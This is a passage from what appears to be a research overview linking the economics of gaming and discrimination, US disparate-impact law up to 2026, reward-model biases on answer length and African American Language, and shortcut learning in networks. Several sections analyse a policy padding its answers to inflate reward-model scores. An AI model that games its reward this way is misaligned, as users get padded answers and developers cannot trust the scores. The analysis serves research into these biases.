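where β is the weight that the judge puts on x, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate. The judge's estimate is β · x plus a constant. A larger β makes people inflate x more. Because some of them are better at this than others, x then becomes a poorer guide to the natural level.

Suppose m is 1, natural level and gaming ability both have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If nobody is gaming the rule, x equals the natural level and the best weight is 1. Once the judge uses a weight of β, the weight that best fits the resulting data is

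1 / (1 + β²).

A judge who adopts a weight of 1 and then collects new data will find that 0.5 fits better. But at 0.5 people inflate x less, so 0.8 fits the next data best. Further rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68, which best fits the data it produces.

A lower weight is even better than settling there. The table shows each rule's average squared error, calculated from the paper's formula with the constant set to its best value. Errors arise because gaming makes the data less informative and because the judge may not use the data in the best way.

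| Rule | Weight used | Weight that best fits the resulting data | Error from less informative data | Error from how the judge uses the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fit once, before any gaming | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Refit until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best fixed weight | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

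With a weight of 0.68, the judge is already using the data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly makes that use almost no worse. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data noticeably more informative. The best weight is 0.59, but a statistician looking at the data produced under that weight would recommend 0.74. The judge has to resist that advice because people would game more if the weight were higher. Frankel and Kartik describe this as committing to underuse the data.

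In this example, taking gaming into account cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.32, and deliberate underuse removes only another 0.03. When natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79 percent of the settled weight, however easy the data are to manipulate. Underuse can matter much more if the people with the lowest natural levels are the best at gaming.

Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to settle on the weight that fits the data, because a college that underused test scores on its own would choose worse students than its rivals. The developer of a language model, by contrast, is well placed to commit, because it can choose a weight on length before training the policy and keep to it. But ordinary training fits the reward model to answers written before the policy has responded to that model. This corresponds to the second row of the table,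 where the judge does no better than by ignoring the data.

The penalty on moving the policy away from its starting point acts somewhat like a lower m. It limits how far the policy can inflate its answers, so length can safely keep more of its weight. Features that are harder to fake need a smaller reduction in weight. In Frankel and Kartik's example of credit scoring, the length of a borrower's credit history may be harder to manipulate than the share of available credit the borrower is using. Similarly, a correct proof in an answer is much harder to fake than a row of headings.

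The result has exceptions. If everyone inflates x by the same amount, the judge can subtract the inflation and loses no information. If the ability to inflate x is itself valuable, the judge may be right to give x more weight. For example, an employer may want people who can raise their output when it counts. In the example above, the conclusion reverses once that ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the judge cares about. It can also reverse if the judge wants x to be high for its own sake. A developer who thinks longer answers help users, because they contain more detail, could reasonably reward length more strongly. If users dislike padding, the developer has another reason to reward length less.

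### Whether any loop still confirms itself

In Arrow's model, acting on a belief about a group makes the belief true, whereas acting on the belief that longer answers are better tends to make it false. In the earlier example, long answers had an average quality of 0.5 and short ones 0. Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and training leads it to pad three-fifths of the short ones without improving them. Long answers then make up 80 percent of the total, and their average quality falls to 0.31. If the policy pads all the short answers, length can no longer be used to predict quality. If it pads only the worst short answers, the average quality of the remaining ones rises, and the advantage of long answers shrinks further.

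The difference comes from what the judged party can change most easily. In Coate and Loury's model, workers who want the better job have to invest in becoming qualified. A policy can raise its score by improving the content of its responses or by adding words, and adding words is usually easier.

A fixed reward model will not reflect the change. Developers can collect new preference data from the trained policy and fit a new reward model, as the judge in Frankel and Kartik's example did. But that judge learned people's true natural levels each time, whereas developers learn only which answers annotators chose. If annotators still prefer the longer answer in 60 percent of pairs, padded answers included, a reward model that can detect only length will again score the longer answer 0.41 points higher. The new data would then still support the belief that long answers are better even though it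 has become false, whereas the employers in Arrow's model end up with an accurate belief.

New data may also lack the comparisons needed to correct a mistake. A policy that has learned to write only long answers gives annotators no short ones to judge, so if developers start from the old reward model, nothing in the new data corrects its low scores for short answers. Onuchic surveys similar problems in hiring, including a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023). In that model, early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn about workers through successes, but if they learn through failures, it grows, and workers who started out almost equal have very different careers. An employer who observes only failures can keep a favoured worker in the job until one occurs, and may never try anyone else.

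The belief about length could also come true, much as in Arrow's model. When a good short answer scores below an equally good long one, training makes the long one more probable. The policy therefore gets more training in writing good long answers, and its short answers may get worse. Annotators would then be right to prefer the long ones. This is a conjecture, and it would hold only if what the policy learns about writing good long answers carries over poorly to short ones. A developer could test it by asking the policy for short answers before and after training and having experts grade both sets.

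These loops should be easier to break than the one in the labour market, because a single developer controls both the reward model and the policy. Coate and Loury remark that a single employer who understood how its standards affected workers would experiment with different ones, but the many separate employers in their model cannot do this effectively. A developer can have the policy write short answers that training had discouraged and pay annotators to compare them carefully with long ones. This will help only if the annotators can judge the content, because otherwise they too will rely on length.

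## Disparate-impact law: when a predictive proxy is still unlawful

The employers in Phelps's and Arrow's models judge workers partly by race or sex because it is profitable. In the United States this is illegal, even if the employer's beliefs about the groups are correct. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, which is called disparate treatment. It also forbids disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. An employer who never considers race can therefore still break the law by requiring a diploma.

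A proxy's accuracy is usually an employer's best defence against a claim of disparate impact, but it is no defence to a claim of disparate treatment.

### A true generalisation about women

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required women to pay 14.84 percent more into its pension fund than comparable men. Retired men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly benefit, but women live longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the higher contributions violated Title VII.

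Both sides accepted the statistic, but Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that many women die younger than the average man. The statute protects "any individual", and he concluded that even a true generalisation about a class does not justify disqualifying a member to whom it does not apply. If a job requires height, for example, an employer may not refuse a tall woman because women are shorter on average.

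The case is harder than the example because a pension fund cannot measure how long an employee will live the way an employer can measure an applicant's height. In Phelps's formula, the fund's test had a g close to 0, so its best estimate for each employee was close to the average for that employee's sex. The Court forbade the fund to base its charges on that estimate, even though the fund had little other information to use.

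The ban makes men pay more. The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. If they earned the same on average, a single rate that raised the same money would be about 2.5 percent above the men's old rate and 10.8 percent below the women's. The Supreme Court did not find this kind of subsidy unusual, since group insurance commonly charges people with different risks the same price. But it refused to order refunds of past contributions, partly because the fund's administrators might reasonably have thought that valid actuarial tables justified the difference in rates.

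The department also argued that it had charged by longevity rather than by sex. The Court rejected this because only sex determined who paid more. A fund that charged smokers less because they die younger would be using a neutral fact, even if more men than women smoked, and any objection would have to rest on disparate impact.

### The diploma at Duke Power

Until 1965, Duke Power Company openly confined Black employees at its generating station in Draper, North Carolina, to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new hires in every department except Labor to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well as a high-school diploma. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify for the better jobs by passing a general intelligence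 test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

These rules did not mention race, but they affected the races very differently. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court reported that 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school by 1960, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The Court traced the difference to the inferior education Black people had received in segregated schools.

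The company had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work. A vice president testified that it expected these requirements to improve the general quality of the workforce. The company's own records suggested that diplomas made little difference. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs well without diplomas, and over sixteen months, white employees without diplomas were promoted at about the same rate as those with them.

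The Court of Appeals had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because good intentions do not excuse a requirement that excludes a group and has no demonstrated connection with the job. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that an employer's test has to assess fitness for the particular job, not "the person in the abstract".

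The proxies in *Griggs* had not been shown to predict job performance. Burger added that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants, and that employers could use tests that reasonably measured job performance. A proxy that does predict performance is therefore much more likely to survive a legal challenge, though it is harder to decide whether it should.

### The three steps

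Courts then disagreed about how strong the employer's justification had to be. As Spiropoulos, in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, recounts, they placed a heavy burden on employers at first but later retreated from it. The retreat went furthest in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided on 5 June 1989. Congress responded in 1991 by writing a test into Title VII. The EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the official text as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces the law, sets out three steps:

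1. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a suitable alternative practice exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

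The statute leaves the definition of a suitable alternative to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. In the earlier cases, the alternative had to serve the employer's legitimate purpose with less harm to the protected group.

Suppose a delivery firm interviews only drivers who live within five miles of its depot, because they tend to stay longer. Sixty of every 100 white applicants live that close, but only 30 of every 100 Black applicants do, so Black applicants get interviews at half the white rate. The Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of disparate impact. The firm answers that nearby drivers stay 14 months on average and others only 10, and that replacing a driver is expensive. An applicant then shows that if the firm let drivers choose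 their starting times and interviewed everyone who could commit to a shift, its drivers would stay just as long, and 55 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants would get interviews. If the firm refuses to make that change, it can lose the case even though distance predicts how long drivers stay.

Two other provisions matter for systems that learn from data. If a worker can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be analyzed separately, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This would help a worker challenging a neural network's decision, because it may be impossible to tell which input caused a rejection. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different pass marks on the basis of race or sex. The legal remedy for a test that is harder on one group is therefore to find a better test rather than add points to that group's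 scores.

### Does accuracy excuse the proxy?

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the business-necessity step offers little protection against discrimination by machine learning. Courts and the Uniform Guidelines allow an employer to justify a practice by showing that it predicts a legitimate outcome, such as sales or length of service. Machine learning finds such predictors, so a competently built model will tend to pass, even if the pattern it has found results from past prejudice.

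Removing race from the inputs does not solve this problem, because other facts about a person can together reveal almost the same information. A less harmful alternative is also hard to find if the facts that predict performance are the same ones that differ between groups. Barocas and Selbst present this outcome as a weakness of the law.

In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Pauline Kim (2017) replies that courts need not read the statute this way. A program that searches thousands of variables for correlations with an outcome is bound to find some. If a correlation were enough to justify the model, the employer would only have to show that the program worked as designed. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is both statistically valid and substantively meaningful, which would exclude patterns that come from unrepresentative data or biased records.

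Some courts have required employers to show more than that a test predicts job performance. Philadelphia's transit authority rejected applicants for its police force who could not run a mile and a half in twelve minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the cutoff had to reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully, and that the authority could not defend it merely by arguing that fitter officers are better officers. When the authority asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Justice Department opposed the request in the *Brief for the United States in Opposition* by Waxman, Lee and colleagues. The authority later produced evidence that satisfied the lower courts and kept its rule, so the standard does not forbid every test that excludes one group more than another.

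Another reply is that the outcome the model predicts may itself be biased. If supervisors rate Black workers unfairly, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will reproduce the unfairness, and its accuracy will not be evidence that it identifies good workers. Barocas and Selbst discuss this danger, which limits their argument to cases where the outcome measures the work fairly or where nobody can prove that it doesn't.

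The third step may also be more useful than they first suggested. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which Barocas later wrote with Emily Black, Kim and others, argues that developers can often find several models with about the same accuracy but different effects on protected groups. The original argument seems strongest where a model predicts a fair measure of performance and a serious search finds no alternative that works as well. Then American law probably allows an accurate proxy that harms a protected group.

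The reply about biased ratings also applies to reward models, which developers usually judge by how often they agree with annotators' choices. A court would need more than that agreement rate to determine whether a model recognises good answers.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has not changed the three steps, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing them and similar rules elsewhere. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce prohibitions on practices with unintended discriminatory effects, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Justice and Energy Departments withdrew their disparate-impact guidance later that year.

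More agencies followed in 2026. In June the Transportation Department announced that its civil rights regulations would cover only intentional discrimination. The Education Department made a similar change in July, which took effect immediately and without public comment (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by early August, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Department of Health and Human Services has issued a final rule that eliminates disparate impact as a basis for finding discrimination in health programmes (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

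The education and health rules implement Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. So if an agency stops enforcing such a rule, a student or patient has no obvious way to enforce it under Title VI.

Title VII is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute and workers can sue. The government has instead challenged how the EEOC interprets the statute. In an opinion dated 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the commission's rules and guidance, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Its main objection is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to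 avoid those results.

The office proposed a much weaker version of the test, summarised in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). Employers would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related. The worker would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that any proposed alternative would serve the employer equally well.

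The presumption in favour of aptitude tests is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to show that a practice is job related, or with *Griggs*, where the employer lost because it had no evidence for its tests. The office's concern about quotas has some basis, since an employer can avoid lawsuits by hiring in proportion. But Title VII already states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply to the opinion that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

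The EEOC has begun to retreat as well. By 8 October it had voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its older guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, argues against the federal retreat in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She considers disparate-impact law one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring tools that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

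The opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Some states have their own versions of the statute. Section 21.122 of the Texas Labor Code also requires an employer to show job-relatedness and business necessity, and it adds disability to the protected traits (reproduced in vLex, *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases*). As of December 2026, an employer therefore faces less risk from federal investigators but can still lose a case in court.

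The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to end its ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. In May, fair housing groups sued the bureau over the revision. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit on 29 October. Rouzer (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers, announced that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

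### Length and dialect under the three steps

No court appears to have applied disparate-impact law to a reward model. Title VII would not cover a model used only to train a chatbot, because the statute governs employment. The analysis below uses the three steps only as a way to reason about two biases.

A disparate-impact claim against a bias toward long answers fails at the first step, because readers who prefer long or short answers are not a protected group. People whose disabilities make padding especially burdensome, such as some screen reader users, might bring a claim under a law that covers disability. They would first need evidence that long answers harm them more than other readers.

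In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They compared AAL with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety that schools and newspapers usually treat as standard.

The researchers drew mainly on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected answer. Removing programming questions left 1,843 examples. The researchers translated the prompts and answers into AAL using twenty rules, ten for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. In earlier studies, AAL speakers had found the grammar rules at least 91.4 percent accurate. They had rated translations made with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only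 3.01 for sounding natural.

The researchers also used 2,365 texts, mostly from Twitter, that people wrote in AAL and others translated into mainstream English. The table gives the main results. The effect sizes are the average difference in score relative to how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Test | Result for the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| Picking the chosen answer after translation into AAL | All were less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average; the drop was statistically significant for 12 |
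| Scoring the same answer in both varieties, machine-translated | All scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Scoring the same text in both varieties, translated by people | 6 favoured mainstream English, 9 favoured AAL, and 2 showed no significant difference |
| Choosing the variety in which to answer an AAL prompt | All favoured a mainstream answer, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 |

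Some of the individual errors were serious. Given the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were also in African American Language (AAL), it preferred an answer that gave a number. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred a sympathetic answer that suggested a vet when the answers were in mainstream English, but a flat refusal when they were in AAL.

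The results for human translations make the evidence less clear. The reward models may have been penalising the awkwardness of the machine translations rather than AAL itself, which would also explain some of the lost accuracy. But the human-translated texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models are not built to score. Mire and colleagues recommend a new collection of prompts and answers written by AAL speakers. It would also help to test mainstream answers made equally awkward without resembling any dialect.

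If the bias is real, the first step is to show a disparity between groups of people, and the size of that disparity depends on the measure. On average, the reward models picked the chosen answer about 78 percent of the time in mainstream English and 74 percent in AAL. The second figure is 95 percent of the first, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the error rate rises from 22 to 26 percent, an increase of nearly a fifth. The gap between racial groups is smaller than the gap between dialects, because many Black users do not write to chatbots in AAL. If half of Black users' messages were in AAL and nobody else's were, the models would be on average two percentage points less accurate for Black users than for others.

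A user also never sees the reward model's choice directly. To complete the first step, someone would have to show that a policy trained on these scores gives worse answers to people who write in AAL. The study did not train any policies.

At the second step, a developer could try to justify the preference for mainstream answers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. If most AAL speakers prefer mainstream answers, rewarding such answers may serve them well. But this does not justify the loss of accuracy on AAL, because a reward model is supposed to distinguish safe answers from dangerous ones, and no user benefits when it fails to do so.

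The justification also depends on the task. If an employer used the reward model to rank job applicants' written answers, Title VII would apply directly. A preference for standard English might be job related for a newspaper's copy editor, but it would be hard to defend for an engine mechanic.

The possible alternatives at the third step depend on why the reward model is less accurate on AAL. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets used to train reward models and suggest that this is part of the reason. The reward model would then be like Phelps's employer with a noisier test for one group, and more examples in AAL should help. If annotators mark AAL down because they regard it as inferior or offensive, more labels from the same annotators will not help. A developer could instead translate existing pairs, keep the original labels, and train the model to give both versions the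 same score. If this worked with little loss of accuracy, refusing to do it would be hard to defend.

Adding a fixed bonus to every answer in AAL would be simpler and might close the average gap, but the reward model would be no better at telling good AAL answers from bad ones. Title VII's ban on adjusting scores by race is about fairness to other candidates and would not literally apply to a bonus for a machine's answers. But it pushes employers toward better measurement, which this reward model also needs.

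### What is wrong with an accurate proxy

Stevens's objection in *Manhart* was that the pension fund treated women as members of a class instead of as individuals. Taken literally, this would rule out too much. Hiring by test score also relies on a generalisation, since some people with low scores would have done the job well. We need to explain why relying on some generalisations wrongs people while relying on others does not.

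Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals means respecting that they partly shape their own lives. A decision-maker does this by paying attention to evidence of the choices a person has made, and by not assuming that the person's group settles what they will choose. A decision-maker may use group statistics, but doing so becomes disrespectful if they ignore better evidence about the person. By this standard, the employer in the first section, who refuses to train any young woman and doesn't ask about her plans, treats her worse than the pension fund treated its female employees, because the fund had no way to find out how long each would live.

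Deborah Hellman bases her objection on social meaning and history. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that a distinction is wrong if it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral standing. Whether it does so depends on the social context, so an accurate distinction can still be demeaning. In later work she argues that we also have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice. In the Duke Power case, for example, segregated schools had given Black workers a worse education, and the diploma rule then kept them in the worst jobs because of it. The rule would have compounded the injustice even if diplomas had predicted performance.

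Hellman's reason against compounding injustice can be outweighed, since an employer may need the skill that bad schools failed to teach. Her account therefore resembles the three steps of disparate-impact law, which allow a harmful requirement if the business needs it and has no better option. Eidelson's account is closer to *Manhart* in its concern for the individual, but is more permissive than *Manhart* when no individual evidence is available.

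If a low score wrongs anyone, it must be a person affected by the score. Neither account gives us a reason to think it can wrong the answer itself, because an answer makes no choices that a judge could ignore, and a judge does not demean it by preferring a longer one.

That person may be a user who writes in AAL and gets worse advice, which is grounds for complaint whether or not anyone intended it. Mire and colleagues also describe research in which speakers felt frustrated at having to switch to mainstream English to get good results. The person may also be a writer. Policies write most of the answers that reward models score, but some preference data contains human writing, and an employer could use a reward model to grade applicants. A scoring system that treats a dialect as a sign of poor quality may also demean, in Hellman's sense, the people who speak it, including those who never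 use a chatbot.

A bias toward length does not insult anyone or add to a past injustice, so developers can decide how much weight to give length by asking how well it predicts quality and how much padding burdens the reader. They cannot decide how to treat dialect in the same way. Even if a penalty on AAL predicted annotators' choices perfectly, that might show only how consistently they marked answers down for using the dialect.

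## Training experiments: whether networks weigh easy features rationally

Researchers cannot tell from real preference data how much weight length deserves, so they can use synthetic data instead. If they plant one feature that points to the correct label 90 percent of the time and another that does so 85 percent of the time, they can calculate how an ideal judge would weigh the two and check whether a trained network does the same.

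### Two planted features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each example in their data belonged to one of two classes and had two hidden features, each a number that tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity was how often its sign gave the right class. The "core" feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the "shortcut" feature's was equal or lower, for example 0.85.

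The researchers separately set a feature's availability, which is how easily a learner can extract it. The networks received each example as a list of 100 numbers that mixed the two features. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the mixture, by 64 in some experiments. This doesn't change how much information the feature carries, because anyone who knew the multiplier could divide by it. An employer who gave more weight to an applicant's sex because the form printed it in larger type would be making a mistake that Phelps's formula cannot explain.

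The two features also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.6 within each class. When the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the ideal rule gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the core feature alone. The shortcut adds little because it mostly repeats information in the core feature, just as length may add little for a judge who has understood an answer's content.

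Hermann and colleagues measured what a trained network relied on by testing it on 900 examples. These covered an even grid of combinations of the two features, including many where the features disagreed. A network that used only the shortcut would score 1 on their scale, and one that used only the core feature would score −1. The ideal rule in the example scores about −0.67. Excess reliance is the network's score minus the ideal rule's.

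Deep networks relied too much on the shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favored the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. One network illustrated in the paper had an excess reliance of 0.53, about a quarter of the distance between using only the core feature and using only the shortcut. Networks with more layers had a larger bias.

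Linear networks, whose output is just a weighted sum of their inputs, were nearly unbiased. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues explain this with an approximation of how very wide networks learn, called the neural tangent kernel. In that approximation, a common type of nonlinear network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

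amplification × μ,

where μ is the feature's average distance from zero within a class. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. The core feature's advantage is therefore only 24 percent, and amplifying the shortcut by more than that reverses the order. The result gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size, and the proof relies on further approximations.

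The pattern also appeared in images. In one test, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the circle's colour was the shortcut. When the circle was four times as large, a standard image-recognition network relied on its colour too much even though it was less predictive. Another test used photographs of land birds and waterbirds. As the background became a better guide to the type of bird, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background reduced the errors.

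### Learning as compression

A learner with little data may have a good reason to start with an easy feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending a message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of many images to someone who already has the images. The sender can first describe a rule that predicts the labels and then send whatever extra information the rule leaves out. For N examples, the cost to minimise is

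total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per label.

Sending a label takes one bit if the rule gave it a probability of 50 percent, and 0.15 bits if the rule gave it 90 percent. This is the same loss as in reward-model training, measured in different units. The excess is the number of bits beyond what someone who knew the true probabilities would need.

Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a robust rule takes 10,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The robust rule takes 9,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per label, so it uses fewer bits in total only beyond 9,000 / 0.2 = 45,000 examples. The table adds a third rule, which memorises many unreliable cues that happen to predict every training label. All figures are invented for illustration.

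| Number of examples | Shortcut (1,000 bits + 0.3 per label) | Robust rule (10,000 bits + 0.1 per label) | Memorised cues (60,000 bits + 0 per label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 11,000 | 60,000 |
| 45,000 | 14,500 | 14,500 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 31,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 500,000 | 151,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 301,000 | 110,000 | 60,000 |

The robust rule is the most economical only between 45,000 and 500,000 examples. The shortcut is more economical below that range, and the memorised cues are more economical above it.

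Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a neural network exactly, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns. They train networks on increasingly large datasets with only one useful feature, and add up the bits wasted before the predictions stop improving. If a network wastes one bit per label on the first 100 examples, half a bit on the next 400 and nothing after that, the description length is 300 bits. A rule is "simple" in this sense if this kind of network learns it from few examples.

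The experiments tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below five or not. In one scenario, the digit always indicated the right answer and its colour did so 75 percent of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on the digit when trained on larger ones.

In the other scenario, colour alone did not predict the label, and the researchers reversed 15 percent of the labels at random, so the digit could predict at most 85 percent of them. Each image also carried a watermark, a pattern in its last column of pixels that came from one of two sets of 50. The watermark indicated which of two colour codes applied to the image. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could therefore read every label from the colour, including the reversed ones. As the theory predicted, networks relied on the digit most at moderate dataset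 sizes and switched to the watermarks when given more data. A network that has switched cannot interpret a new watermark, so more data can make it less reliable outside the training set.

Across all the variations tested, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which networks switched. The real switches were more gradual than the predicted ones. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, because estimating a description length requires training many of them from scratch.

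This is good evidence that we can forecast which feature networks will rely on from how fast they learn each one alone and how well each predicts the label. But the description lengths in the forecast come from the learning speeds of the same kind of network, so we can't use the experiment to judge whether those speeds are reasonable. If a network were needlessly slow to learn digit shapes, their description length would be high, and its reliance on colour would look efficient.

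The theory suggests that even a weak proxy can be worth learning if it is simple. If annotators choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, knowing the lengths saves only about 0.029 bits per comparison, but over 100,000 comparisons that is about 2,900 bits. Preference data could also contain something like the watermarks. Some datasets combine comparisons from several sources, and a feature that reveals the source might help a reward model predict that source's labelling errors. Such a feature would be more worth learning in a larger dataset.

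### Why training finds the shortcut first

Several papers from 2026 study why gradient descent, the step-by-step method that reduces a network's loss, picks up shortcuts early.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network trained on labels that depend on whether two inputs are the same or different. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn them in combination. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially from the start. The weight on the true rule can also grow in proportion to its size, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs (about ten for 100 inputs).

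The shortcut then slows learning of the true rule. The loss in the proof has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, where each pair's gradient is proportional to 1 − P, and P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. The value of 1 − P is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 0.02 when it leads by four. So if length alone put the chosen answer several points ahead in most pairs, a reward model would learn very little about content from those pairs.

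LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the trained network is right on almost every example where the shortcut works and wrong on almost every exception. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. In simulations with more frequent exceptions, the networks learned the true rule but also kept the shortcut.

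A simplified version of their model, with a single unit, helps locate the mistake. A network that has learned only the shortcut settles on a lead of ln((1 − λ)/λ) points, where λ is the share of exceptions. If λ is 10 percent, the lead is 2.2 points, or a probability of 90 percent. That is the correct weight for a judge who can detect nothing else, like the 0.41 points for longer answers in the first section. The network goes wrong by taking so long to learn the true rule. If the weight on that rule starts at 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut when exceptions make up 1 percent of the examples as when they make up 10 percent.

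*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that networks learn the shortcut faster at first, using the neural tangent kernel and a different model of the data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend the analysis to the end of training, and find that even linear networks can depend heavily on shortcuts. In their model the training examples fall into clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. In the simplest case, the final weight on the feature that identifies a cluster has the size

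w = π · m / (v + π · m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. If m is 1 and v is 0.5, a cluster with 90 percent of the examples gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 10 percent gets 0.17. If v is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91.

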